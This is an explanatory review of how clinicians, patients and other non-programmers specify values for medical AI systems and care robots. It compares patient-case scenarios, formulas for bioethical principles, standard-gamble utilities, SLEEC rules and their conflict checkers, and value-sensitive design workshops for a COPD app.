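# How clinicians, patients and other non-specialists specify AI values through scenarios

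## Stating values by scenario and by formal specification

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that advises on treatment, or shares out scarce care, has to weigh one value against another. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) define human values broadly, as the principles, standards and preferences that reflect people's goals and guide their behaviour. Doctors, nurses and patients know a good deal about the values at stake in medicine, but few could write them down in a form a computer can run. They can instead judge concrete situations and leave the exact formulation to someone else, or to a learning algorithm. The alternative is to write the values directly as equations or rules.

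### One conflict in two forms

In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues describe a seriously ill patient who needs surgery at once. The operation would do the patient the most good, but it carries a risk and causes some short-term harm even when it goes well. They conclude that the clinician should put the benefit first if the risk is low enough and the benefit is close to certain.

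A doctor can consider this conflict through a specific case. She reads half a page about the patient's age, frailty and pain, the proposed operation and the likely result, then says whether she would operate. This description is a scenario, a short, concrete account of a situation for someone to judge. A scenario about one patient is called a patient case. Presenting such cases to doctors is one form of elicitation, meaning any procedure for getting people to reveal what they value, by asking them, showing them something or having them choose.

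A computer cannot act on "low enough" until someone replaces the phrase with a number. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who worked with doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, suggest one possible formula for benefit or harm. It takes a score for each relevant feature of the patient's condition before the treatment, subtracts the score afterwards, and adds up the differences:

alignment = (c₁ − c₁′) + (c₂ − c₂′) + …

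Here c is the score before and c′ the score after, and a high score means a bad condition, so a positive total means the patient has gained. Suppose that only pain and frailty count, each on a scale from 0 to 2. Surgery reduces pain from 2 to 0 but raises frailty from 1 to 2. The total is (2 − 0) + (1 − 2) = +1, and a program running the formula would record a benefit. This version gives pain and frailty equal weight and has no term for the chance that the patient dies during surgery. Most doctors would consider that chance without prompting, but a formula includes it only if its author remembers to add it.

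Some values are better expressed as a rule than as a sum. The same team's rule for consent is that the patient must know what follows from accepting or refusing a treatment, unless the patient prefers not to know. A formal specification states what a system should do or value in a language with exact meaning. A formula like the one above is a formal specification, and so is a rule like this one if each of its terms has an exact test. The doctor who judged the surgery case and the patient are both non-technical stakeholders, people who have a stake in the system or expertise about its setting but no training in programming or formal methods.

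### Four principles and no ranking

Medical ethics usually relies on four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (the duty to do good), non-maleficence (the duty to avoid harm) and justice. The American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed the list, and Raanan Gillon explained it to British doctors in *Medical ethics* (1994). Autonomy is the patient's capacity to decide for herself after deliberation, and respecting it requires doctors to obtain consent, keep confidences and not deceive. Gillon wants doctors to consider beneficence and non-maleficence together, because almost every attempt to help somebody also risks hurting them. Justice means deciding fairly between competing claims, such as when there are more patients than beds.

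Even a single principle can mean different things for different patients. In Gillon's example, one woman with breast cancer may consider a mastectomy a clear benefit, while for another the harm of losing a breast may outweigh the benefit of a longer life.

All four principles are "prima facie" duties, a term from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Each one binds unless it conflicts with another, and then the doctor has to choose between them without a set method. Gillon concedes that this annoys people who expect a computer to work out the answer from the facts. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* that the omission is deliberate. It leaves room for reasonable doctors to settle the same conflict differently.

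Beauchamp and Childress describe how people reason through a conflict. In a passage that *Compassionate Principlism* quotes, a physician must either stay late with a patient or take her son to the library as she promised. She asks how urgent the library trip is, whether it could wait and whether a colleague could take over. If the patient would probably die without her, she stays. They call this balancing, and it produces a judgment about one case. In a second procedure, which they call specification, people draft more specific policies from general norms, but they write them in ordinary prose that a machine could not execute. In Beauchamp and Childress's view, no moral theory has produced a fully specified system of norms for health care, which is probably a warning for anyone trying to write one for an AI system.

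Some ethicists do rank the principles. The Spanish bioethicist Diego Gracia places non-maleficence and justice on a first level, as duties that hold whatever the people involved want, and beneficence and autonomy on a second, because these depend on each person's own plans and family values. *Limits of life and ethical imperatives* applies his order to babies born at the edge of viability, where the duty not to cause useless pain to a baby born at 22 weeks overrides the parents' wish that doctors try everything. A program could apply this order by rejecting any option that fails the first level. But every operation does harm, so a flat ban on harm would rule out surgery. Gracia's order gives sensible results only after someone has judged which pain is useless in the particular case.

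### Why the form matters

Software engineers face the same choice of form when they ask future users what a program should do. Damas, Lambeau and colleagues use a train controller as their example in *Generating Annotated Behavior Models from End-User Scenarios*. In one scenario, the controller starts the train, a passenger presses the alarm, and the controller stops the train and opens the doors. In another, which the user marks as forbidden, the controller starts the train and immediately opens the doors. Anyone who has taken a train could supply these scenarios. But neither includes the underlying rule that the doors stay closed while the train is moving, and neither covers an alarm pressed while the train is standing still.

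Once the rule is written out, a computer can apply it at every moment of every journey, and can also examine it before the train ever runs. Van Lamsweerde and Willemet (1998), in *Inferring declarative requirements specifications from operational scenarios*, argue that analysts need explicit statements to find out whether a set of requirements contradicts itself or has gaps. A hospital could use the same kind of check to learn whether its rule on informing patients ever conflicts with its rule on respecting their wishes, before the conflict affected a patient.

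Explicit formulas also let critics identify exactly what they object to, because anyone can read the terms. Yu and colleagues give the example of the standard equation for estimating kidney function from a blood test, which helps determine who qualifies for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended a correction for whether the patient was Black. The equation's designers had added the correction to make the estimate more accurate, and Yu and colleagues argue that prioritizing accuracy over other goals was already a value judgment. In 2020, major hospitals began to object, partly because the correction could delay a patient's eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force then recommended an equation without race.

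All this requires a great deal of foresight from whoever writes the specification. For the surgery case, the writer would have to decide how much pain relief makes up for how much frailty, what risk of death is too high, and whether either answer changes with the patient's age, all before meeting a patient whose case raises these questions. A doctor judging one case can skip nearly all of this. But the doctor's verdict on a 73-year-old contains no explicit answer for a patient of 83, or for the same patient at twice the risk. Somebody has to infer those answers and may infer them wrongly.

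Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that medical professionals can more easily say whether a treatment served a value when they have a concrete patient to think about, but they offer no comparison to support this. Other researchers prefer cases because they distrust the answers to abstract questions. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, warn that people asked directly what matters to them tend to give the answer that sounds good. Chandak and colleagues cite evidence that the priorities physicians profess diverge from the decisions they make. That divergence is a reason to observe choices, and it counts against any specification that simply records the principles experts state when asked.

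### From hypothetical cases to numbers

Medical researchers were turning answers about imaginary cases into numbers long before language models existed. Decision analysis, which has been used in medicine since the 1950s, splits a hard choice into the probability of each outcome and a number for how much the patient values that outcome, called a utility.

The standard gamble is the classic way to obtain one. An interviewer offers the patient two options. The first is to go on living with the condition for certain. The second is a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills, painlessly and soon. The interviewer changes p until the patient no longer prefers either option. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, the treatment is worth

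p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

on average, and since the patient finds the two options equally good, the condition must be worth p as well. A patient who is indifferent when the treatment has an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death has given the condition a utility of 0.8.

That number can then be used to work out choices the patient was never asked about. An operation with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death is worth 0.9, which is more than 0.8, so the patient should have it. If the chance of full health is 70%, the operation is worth 0.7 and the patient should decline it. The reasoning assumes that people choose, or would want to choose, by averaging the worth of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, as expected utility theory prescribes.

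McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) did something close to this for a real version of the surgery conflict. They interviewed patients with operable lung cancer, for whom surgery might bring longer survival than radiotherapy but also carried a risk of immediate death. The patients talked only about risk, and they were quite averse to dying at once. When the researchers combined these attitudes with the survival figures, the recommended treatment changed to radiotherapy for several patients.

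In a British study, *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of life with seizures from a brain tumour, revised them with patients and clinicians, and put them to 302 members of the public online. Respondents compared ten years in the described state with a gamble between ten years of perfect health and death within a week, and the probabilities changed in steps of ten percentage points. The mean utility ranged from 0.504 for one seizure a year without loss of awareness down to 0.337 for at least one a week with impaired awareness. For a single seizure lasting a day, the team replaced death in the gamble with a severe but survivable state, because hardly anyone can sensibly weigh one bad day against immediate death. Respondents had already valued that state in an ordinary gamble.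 If its utility is h, and p is the chance of perfect health at which the respondent finds the gamble and the seizure equally good, the seizure has utility p + (1 − p) × h.

Taken at face value, 0.504 means that the average respondent was nearly indifferent between ten years with one seizure a year and an even chance of perfect health or death. The descriptions did include the worry and isolation that seizures can bring, but it is unclear how many people would accept those odds in real surgery. Patients can also struggle with gamble questions. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire in patients* mentions an earlier postal version that failed because many patients had trouble understanding the task.

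In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between two or more options that differ in several features at once. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much each feature matters to people, without asking about gambles.

Gillon distrusted such numerical methods for deciding who gets care. He argued that economists' rationing formulas leave out moral concerns such as equal access and patients' own choices, and he thought it safer to improve existing compromises gradually. His criticism is fair when a single number is used to settle a question of justice. A utility from a standard gamble measures how bad someone thinks a condition is, but does not account for consent or fairness between patients.

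### Accuracy, translation and coverage

Scenarios and formal specifications can each succeed or fail on three points. The first is accuracy, or how closely the recorded values match the person's actual values. Accuracy needs to be tested separately because a clear answer can still be a poor guide to what someone values. For example, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that surgery appealed to people more, relative to radiotherapy, when the researchers described outcomes as chances of living rather than chances of dying.

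Translation, the step from judgments to rules or formulas or back again, can lose or add information. In the seizure study, the mean utility for the mildest type of seizure was 0.607, with a standard deviation of 0.372, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1. Some respondents must have disagreed sharply, and an economic model that uses only the mean leaves out that disagreement.

Coverage is the share of situations a system may encounter that the scenarios or rules address. The patient's utility of 0.8 covers every treatment that ends in either full health or death, whatever the odds. It gives no guidance on an operation that might leave the patient alive but paralysed, so somebody would have to ask the patient about that outcome.

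## Asking clinicians and other non-programmers to write the specification

The most direct way to get a formal specification of clinical values is to write one with clinicians. Researchers and doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona tried to express the four principles of medical ethics as equations. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers in Britain, Canada and Italy developed a small rule language for non-programmers, and have often tried it out on care robots and medical software.

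### Three doctors and four principles

In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (2024), Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues describe software that would help medical staff decide when to follow a protocol and when to break it. Such software needs a value semantics, an exact account of when an action promotes or demotes a named value. Over several months in 2023 and 2024, the researchers tried to work one out for the four principles in long discussions with three of the hospital's doctors.

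They first divided the principles into two groups, following the ethicist Robert Veatch. Beneficence and non-maleficence are consequence-based values, so an action serves them if it leaves the patient better off, or at least unharmed. Autonomy and justice are duty-based, so a doctor who misinforms a patient violates the patient's autonomy even if the patient recovers completely.

For the consequence-based values, the team proposed a general equation:

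alignment = G( g₁(c₁, c₁′) + g₂(c₂, c₂′) + … )

As in the surgery example, c and c′ describe the patient before and after the action. A function g turns each change into a number, and G turns the total into a score. The sum of differences in that example is the simplest version, in which every g subtracts and G leaves the total unchanged. The action does not appear in the equation, so an operation and a course of tablets that leave the patient in the same state get the same score.

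The doctors also helped choose the features. The team wanted features that apply to patients with any diagnosis and arrived at thirteen, including age, frailty, expected survival, pain, emotional distress, social support and ability to manage everyday activities such as eating and washing. This list is probably the most useful product of the discussions, since few programmers would have thought to ask about a patient's family or frailty index.

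Not all of these features suit the simple equation. It treats a decrease as an improvement, but the index for everyday activities rises as a patient recovers, so somebody has to reverse that scale first. Age is harder to handle because no treatment changes it. Age before minus age after is always zero, so the equation leaves out a feature the doctors considered potentially relevant. The general form is only a little better, because each g takes a single feature, which leaves no direct way to make pain relief count for more at age 85 than at 45.

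The paper is also unclear about how finished the equations were. Its introduction claims clear equations for beneficence and non-maleficence, but a later section leaves the functions g and G to a follow-up study, in which clinicians would judge patient cases in a questionnaire. The discussions had therefore produced a general form and a list of features, but the equation cannot be used to score anyone without g and G. The team found the discussions slow, and even finished functions would have represented the views of only three doctors.

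For autonomy, the group agreed on three norms. One is the consent rule given earlier, about informing the patient. The others are that doctors must respect her wishes about treatment and that nobody may coerce or persuade her into a decision. Each norm scores 1 if the staff kept it and 0 if they broke it, and the team suggested adding up the scores with a weight w for each:

autonomy = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃

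A weighted sum lets a high score on one norm make up for a low score on another. With three equal weights, a doctor who keeps two norms but pressures the patient into surgery still scores two thirds. This is hard to reconcile with the team's account of duty-based values, in which misinforming a patient is never acceptable. Multiplying the three scores would fit that account better, because a single zero would make the product zero.

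The variables also leave out one of the norms. The three variables for autonomy record whether the patient understood the instructions, whether she received information about each treatment, and whether she decided free of pressure. None records whether the doctors did what she wanted. A single patient case could have exposed this gap. If an informed patient understands the instructions and freely refuses surgery, but the surgeon operates anyway, all three variables still equal 1.

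The medical team has to supply the zeros and ones, because software would otherwise need to interpret consent forms and bedside conversations. The formula only combines the team's judgments about autonomy.

The team assigned no variables to justice. Whether a decision about one patient is just depends partly on what similar patients received, which a description of a single patient does not include. The team also did not find clear norms for justice.

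### A rule for opening the curtains

Rules may be easier for non-programmers to write than equations. In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed a procedure for writing rules for a robot. Ethicists, lawyers and experts on the robot's setting first list the relevant principles and the robot's abilities. They then draft a rule, look for conflicts and revise the rule until they find no more. The results are called SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. Other researchers then designed a formal language, close to English, for writing these rules.

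Townsend's main example, which Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, analyse in detail, concerns a robot in a nursing home. A first draft in the formal language might be:

`when CurtainsRequested then OpenCurtains`

The request is the trigger and opening the curtains is the response. Both are events, things that happen at a particular moment. Suppose the authors want the robot to be prompt, and want a person to step in if the motor jams. They can add a deadline with "within" and a fallback with "otherwise":

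`when CurtainsRequested then OpenCurtains within 1 minute otherwise CallCarer within 5 minutes`

If the curtains are still closed after a minute, the robot has five more minutes to call a carer. Then somebody points out that the user may be undressed. To deal with this, the authors need a measure, a fact that the robot can check whenever it needs to. They attach an exception, known as a defeater:

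`unless userUndressed then not OpenCurtains within 1 minute`

In Townsend's version, the robot also tells the user why the curtains must stay closed. Under a second exception, the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed. Each exception exists because somebody imagined a situation in which the previous draft would have gone wrong, so this method also uses scenarios, although the final text contains only the rule.

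The word "unless" is easy to misread. Troquard and colleagues consider the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Most people would take it to mean that Ana misses the meeting if she is in Rome, but a speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may join remotely from there. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, they conclude that the sentence means only that Ana attends if she is not in Rome. A rule that should also cover the exception needs an "in which case" clause specifying what to do then.

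Under the first autonomy norm from Hospital del Mar, a patient must know the implications of treatment unless she prefers not to. On Quine's reading, this does not forbid a doctor to tell her even if she prefers not to know. The Barcelona team intended the norm to include a right to remain uninformed, so a programmer would have to add "in which case do not inform her".

When a rule has several exceptions, its authors also have to know which one wins. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues give a rule for a robot that coaches diabetes patients through exercises. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. There are three exceptions, in this order:

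- If she did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages her.
- If it has already encouraged her, it asks how she would like to continue.
- If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

In this team's translation, an exception takes effect only if all the earlier ones also hold. So a patient who finished every repetition but hurt her knee would still see the next exercise a minute later. De Sanctis and colleagues argue that this order avoids needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software.

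In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues describe a different convention, under which the last exception that holds seems to decide alone. The same wording would then bring the nurse, as a physiotherapist reading the English text would probably expect. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) also objects that treating "unless" as a logical connective the way Quine does produces inconsistencies, and it reformulates the curtain rule to avoid them.

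### What a checker looks for

Once the rules have an exact meaning, software can search them for faults before anyone builds the robot. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the most serious fault, a clash between rules, with three abstract events, A, B and C. The clash is easier to see if A is a patient's admission to hospital, B a blood test and C a meal.

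| Rule | Formal version | Hospital version |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | when A then B within 5 hours | Take blood within five hours of admission. |
| R2 | when B then C within 5 hours | Serve a meal within five hours of the blood test. |
| R3 | when A then not C within 10 hours | Serve no meal in the first ten hours after admission. |

Each rule sounds reasonable, and three different people might have written them. But if a patient arrives at noon, R1 requires the blood test by 5 p.m., R2 then requires a meal by 10 p.m. at the latest, and R3 forbids a meal until after 10 p.m. The staff cannot admit anyone without breaking a rule. This is a vacuous conflict, in which triggering a rule leads to a clash whatever else happens.

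Without R1, whether the rules conflict depends on when the blood test takes place. Suppose the patient arrives at hour 1 and has the test at hour 2. The meal is then due by hour 7, but R3 forbids it until hour 11. If the test takes place at hour 8 instead, the meal is due by hour 13, so the kitchen can serve it after the ban ends at hour 11. A conflict that arises only after certain sequences of events is called a situational conflict. R1 made the conflict unavoidable by requiring the test in the first five hours.

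A rule is redundant if the other rules already imply it. To test for this, the checker searches for a course of events that breaks the rule but satisfies all the others. If none exists, the rule is redundant. Redundancy does no immediate harm, but it makes later changes harder, because someone may delete a rule while other rules still impose the same requirement.

The other two faults concern whether the rules as a whole serve their purpose. Rules are insufficient if a robot could obey all of them and still cause a harm that the rule writers have listed. They are over-restrictive if they prevent the robot from doing something it exists to do. Somebody has to state the harm or the purpose first, so the insufficiency check covers only dangers that the rule writers have already thought of.

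Feng and colleagues recommend repairing conflicts before running these checks. The checker considers only sequences of events that obey every rule, and in the hospital example, any sequence that includes an admission breaks at least one. The checker would therefore not detect a harm that could happen to an admitted patient.

Calinescu and colleagues show a conflict and an over-restrictive rule in ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It must also call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, the robot must call by minute three but may not call before minute four.

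The suggested repair shortens the ban on calling to one minute. This removes the contradiction, but it also weakens the user's refusal, since after a minute no rule stops the robot from calling against her wishes. An exception for smoke alarms would have kept the refusal in force whenever there was no fire. The software can confirm that a repair removes the conflict, but choosing between repairs is a decision about values. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar clash, between a rule that requires notifying a caregiver and a rule that blocks the notification, as a trade-off between non-maleficence and the user's autonomy and privacy.

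The same rule about falls is over-restrictive because an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for help for the person who needs it most. The ban can be limited to users who respond, but the robot then needs a way to tell whether they do, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising an answer. A nurse who pictured somebody unconscious on the floor would have noticed the problem at once. The checker detects it only because the stated purpose includes helping such a person.

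### Relations that authors leave unsaid

Early checkers treated the names of events as meaningless labels. Feng and colleagues give two rules for a device with a low battery, one requiring it to mute notifications and the other to send the user a warning. A person sees that the device cannot usefully do both at once, but the checker reported no conflict because it treated MuteNotifications and SendUserWarning as unrelated words.

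The people writing the rules could add such facts by hand, but people rarely think to mention what seems obvious. Feng and colleagues therefore gave the job to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Their method, RAINCOAT, sends the model the names of all the events and measures, with a definition and an example of each relation it should identify. One event may contradict another, as opening a door contradicts closing it. It may also always have to come before another, or imply another, as drinking water implies drinking liquid. A philosopher on the team helped choose terms for these relations that other non-programmers would find natural.

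The model has to generate reasoning before each verdict, because the team found that this reduced contradictory answers. A simple logical filter then removes relations that conflict with others. If the output includes both that one event always precedes another and that the two always happen together, the filter drops the second relation. The people who wrote the rules check the remaining relations.

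This last check is essential because, of the 103 relations the model proposed across nine existing projects, a majority of the human reviewers accepted only 53. For a car that gives way to emergency vehicles, they accepted 6 out of 25. Reviewing took 4 to 30 minutes per project. With the accepted relations added, the checker found 13 faults that earlier analysis had missed, and the reviewers considered all of them relevant. Six were vacuous conflicts, five of them in the rules for DAISY, a system that guides patients through triage in an emergency department. Feng and colleagues did not count the relations the model missed, so more conflicts may remain.

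### What happened when non-programmers wrote rules

In the trials, non-technical people have been able to write SLEEC rules, but they have needed a good deal of help to get them right. Publications on SLEEC regularly make a stronger claim, describing the language as accessible to lawyers, ethicists and other non-technical people.

In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) brought together eight people: two engineers, a doctor, a lawyer, a psychologist, a safety analyst, a philosopher and an ethicist. The participants read a description of what a system could do and wrote rules for it, then checked the rules with the researchers. The software found 40 faults in the resulting 233 rules.

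Much of their frustration came from the tool and had little to do with ethics. The first version did not point out a misspelled name, an undefined event or a measure with the wrong type of value, so people had to guess what was wrong, as beginners in any programming language do. The fault reports were also hard to use because they explained a conflict by printing the value of every measure at every moment, and projects in the team's collection had 25 measures on average. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) identifies the same difficulty in another checker's output and uses a language model to explain that output in ordinary words.

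Kolyakov and colleagues then added automatic completion and error messages, and limited the conflict reports to the measures that appear in the conflicting rules. They tested the new version with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer, and all four worked faster with it. The psychologist's time for a situational conflict fell by more than half and the doctor's by about a quarter. Each person used the old and new versions on different projects, so part of the gain may have come from easier cases. The new reports on insufficient rules were less successful. They listed rules that might need changing, which helped when there were three candidates but much less when there were nine.

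Feng and colleagues tested the whole RAINCOAT method on two medical systems. Tabiat is a smartphone app that tracks symptoms of chronic lung disease for doctors, and Casper is a robot that helps people with dementia at home. A philosopher and a psychologist worked as one pair, and a lawyer and a doctor as the other. Each pair first wrote rules for one system without the checker, then wrote rules for the other system with the full method.

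| Procedure | System | Authors | Rules | Faults in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, no checker | Tabiat | Philosopher, psychologist | 19 | 0 |
| Guidance, no checker | Casper | Lawyer, doctor | 57 | 36 |
| Guidance and checker | Casper | Philosopher, psychologist | 26 | 0 |
| Guidance and checker | Tabiat | Lawyer, doctor | 28 | 0 |

The guidance was to go through the system's abilities and ask which principles are relevant to each one. It led the lawyer and the doctor to write 57 rules, too many for them to check by hand. These rules had 36 faults: 22 vacuous conflicts, 2 situational conflicts and 12 redundancies. (The paper's running text gives a total of 34, but its own breakdown adds up to 36.) The 19 rules written without guidance had no faults, mainly because they covered fewer of the app's abilities and each required a separate response.

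With the checker, both pairs removed every fault within three rounds of revision, but this took at least twice as long as guided writing alone. The participants said the tests for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness made them confident that they had written enough rules, and they wished they had had these tests for the 57.

Different people wrote the set of 57 rules for Casper and the set of 26, so the difference does not show that the checker reduced the number of rules. The experiment was also small, with only five non-technical stakeholders in the whole evaluation. All five co-authored the paper, although the team kept them apart from the people who developed the method. A busy ward nurse with no stake in the project might not persist through three rounds.

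These trials also barely test whether the rules are accurate. The researchers counted rules and faults and measured the time taken, but a consistent set of rules can still misstate what the people who wrote it value. The researchers did not give those people new situations to see whether the finished rules matched their own answers.

### From rules to a working robot

By 2026, researchers had turned to getting machines to follow the rules. Calinescu and colleagues set out five stages: listing the system's abilities, writing the rules, checking them, building them into the system and verifying the result. If the participants cannot complete a stage, even after going back to earlier ones, the project should stop. The team considers this a success because it prevents the use of a system that could violate people's norms.

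Participants do much of the translation in the second stage, where they replace each principle with a proxy that the machine can detect. For ALMI, the proxy for autonomy is assent, which the robot detects through voice recognition. This makes the principle usable, but assent is only part of autonomy. A confused user who says yes to everything, or one who agrees because the robot keeps asking, would satisfy the proxy.

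Verification checks whether a detailed model of the robot follows the rules. In the team's example, engineers have accidentally programmed ALMI to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a pasta dish. The software produces a minute-by-minute record in which five minutes pass before the emergency call, although the rule allows four. The engineers can then correct the design before the fault delays help for a real user.

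De Sanctis and colleagues' system, SLEEC@run.time, enforces the rules while the robot is operating. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary software. One component translates sensor readings into the conditions that appear in the rules. A second works out which responses the rules require, and a third turns these into tasks that override the robot's existing plans. Because the rules are separate from the rest of the software, a hospital could change them without reprogramming the robot.

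Translating sensor readings into the terms of a rule also involves value judgments. One of the nine rules for the exercise robot applies when the room is "too warm", which the program defines as 26 degrees Celsius or more. This threshold matters because the rule involves a trade-off between a patient's wish to keep the door closed for privacy and the danger of exercising in a hot room. Someone who read only the English rule would not know the threshold.

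In 750 simulated tests with random combinations of conditions, the system always selected the response that the rules required. The robot received it after 76 milliseconds on average, a delay that no patient would notice. The time needed to evaluate the rules grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it was only about 15 milliseconds at the size of the largest real rule set the team considered. A demonstration on a humanoid robot also worked, although this prototype did not yet handle time limits such as the minute's rest between exercises.

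The correct answers in those 750 tests came from the rules themselves, so the tests show that the machine follows its rules, including the one that would present the next exercise to a patient with a hurt knee. To evaluate the rules themselves, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts, all computer-science researchers who had published on SLEEC. The team reports no interviews with patients, nurses or physiotherapists.

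Even these four reviewers disagreed about which value a rule served. The rule forbids the robot to share a patient's data without her consent. Two reviewers thought it protects her autonomy, while another considered it a legal requirement that does nothing to promote autonomy. The team sided with that reviewer and relabelled the rule as protecting privacy, which did not change the robot's behaviour.

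## Drawing out values with stories and workshops

The people in the SLEEC trials started writing rules almost at once. With a new system, though, often nobody knows yet which values matter, what each one means in that setting or where they conflict. Designers can find out by giving the people concerned a short story about the system to discuss. The discussion produces a list of values with their local meanings and known conflicts, rather than a fitted model, in which an algorithm estimates from people's answers how much each value counts.

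### Value-sensitive design

Most of this work belongs to value-sensitive design, which researchers have been developing since the mid-1990s. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes it as a systematic way to account for human values throughout the design of a technology. "Value" again has a broad meaning, which covers protection from flooding as well as fairness. Designers identify the stakeholders, study their experiences and priorities, and examine how technical choices would help or hinder what they value. They include indirect stakeholders, who rarely use the system but live with its effects. If a nurse uses a program to decide which patients to see first, the waiting patients are indirect stakeholders.

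A value scenario is a story written to draw out people's values. It can follow a technology through months of use and include its effects on relatives or on a crowded doctor's surgery, whereas a patient case usually stops at one decision.

Few medical AI projects seem to have used the approach seriously. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026) cites a review that screened 819 articles on value-sensitive design, AI and healthcare and found meaningful engagement in only nine.

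### Three stories about a lung app

Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, set out a detailed procedure in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025). They tried it on Aerial, an app for people with the lung disease COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease). The app combines a 12-item questionnaire with measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature to estimate the risk of a flare-up. It then recommends anything from breathing exercises to contacting a professional immediately. Recommending a doctor too readily adds to the pressure on healthcare, while recommending one too late may harm the patient.

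| Session | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Focus group | A general practitioner (GP), a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients | Material for two personas and three value scenarios |
| Identification workshop | Three members of TNO's own staff | Ten values |
| Specification workshop | A pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD | Three ranked factors, with acceptable advice for each level |

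The focus group talked about the dilemmas of living with COPD and treating it. The researchers used these accounts to create two personas, fictional users with different experiences, opinions and values. They then wrote three scenarios about responsibility, the focus group's main concern, in which the app's behaviour was already fixed.

In the identification workshop, the team hung the scenarios on the wall as illustrated posters and handed out a list of common healthcare values. The facilitator asked what the app should do in each scenario and why, and which circumstances mattered. Participants wrote down their thoughts alone for five minutes before anyone spoke, so the most outspoken person would not influence the others.

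One participant said a patient shouldn't go to the doctor for every cough. The group then debated whether the app could fairly recommend more visits for a smoker with worse symptoms than for a non-smoker who looked after herself and might also like to see a doctor, perhaps for company. The facilitator asked whether the app should consider smoking at all. One person answered that smokers who felt judged would hide the habit, and that they had a right to keep it private. Another objected that an app that ignored smoking would relieve symptoms without addressing their cause. A designer learns more from this exchange than from a list that includes "privacy" and "well-being", because the exchange identifies a question in the app where the two values conflict.

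The ten values were trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. Participants found it hard to name values and mostly gave personal examples. The facilitator suggested a value for each example and checked it with the speaker where possible. The researchers categorised the remaining examples afterwards, so some of the ten labels depend on their interpretation.

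Ziegfeld and colleagues recruited their own coworkers because they were available, so no patient or outside clinician took part in the step that produced the list of ten values. They present the list only as an illustration of the method, but the pilot still cannot show whether the method captures what patients value.

### From values to advice

To get from a value to a feature of the app, the team started from the value hierarchy, an idea from the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel. It has three levels, shown here for the lung app:

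- **Value:** patient well-being.
- **Norm:** make flare-ups less likely.
- **Design requirement:** the app calculates the risk of a flare-up and recommends ways to prevent it.

The hierarchy makes it easy to ask what a feature is for, but it does not show how values affect each other over time. In an example from Ziegfeld and colleagues, a patient whom the app advises to stay at home may feel more independent at first but later feel unsupported and overwhelmed.

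The team broke values down into "contributors", measurable factors that raise or lower them. Pain reduces well-being, for instance, while social support contributes to both well-being and autonomy. The researchers took the contributors from the literature and, to save time, covered only three values: autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare.

In the specification workshop, the three participants chose the contributors that mattered most for the app's advice and ranked them on a board, leaving larger gaps for larger differences in importance. They put poker chips on a five-point scale for each contributor to mark which advice was acceptable at each level: green for care at home without medication, yellow for medication, and red for contacting a professional that day. They then discussed exceptional situations and combinations of contributors.

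The prepared cards included pain, but the participants explained that COPD patients more often struggle for breath, and they wrote "shortness of breath" on a blank card. Their top three were shortness of breath, therapy adherence (how far the patient follows the prescribed treatment) and lifestyle, although a later passage in the paper says the group left out lifestyle because it overlapped with adherence.

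When contributors pointed to different advice, the group wanted the most cautious advice to win. This is easy to write as a formula. If home care is 1, medication is 2 and contacting a professional is 3, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the advice for each contributor alone, then

advice = max(a₁, a₂, a₃)

Three contributors with five levels each can combine in 125 ways (5 × 5 × 5), and the group's decisions about 15 levels would cover them all. But participants could put several chips on one level if they found more than one kind of advice acceptable, and a programmer would then have to choose which kind to use.

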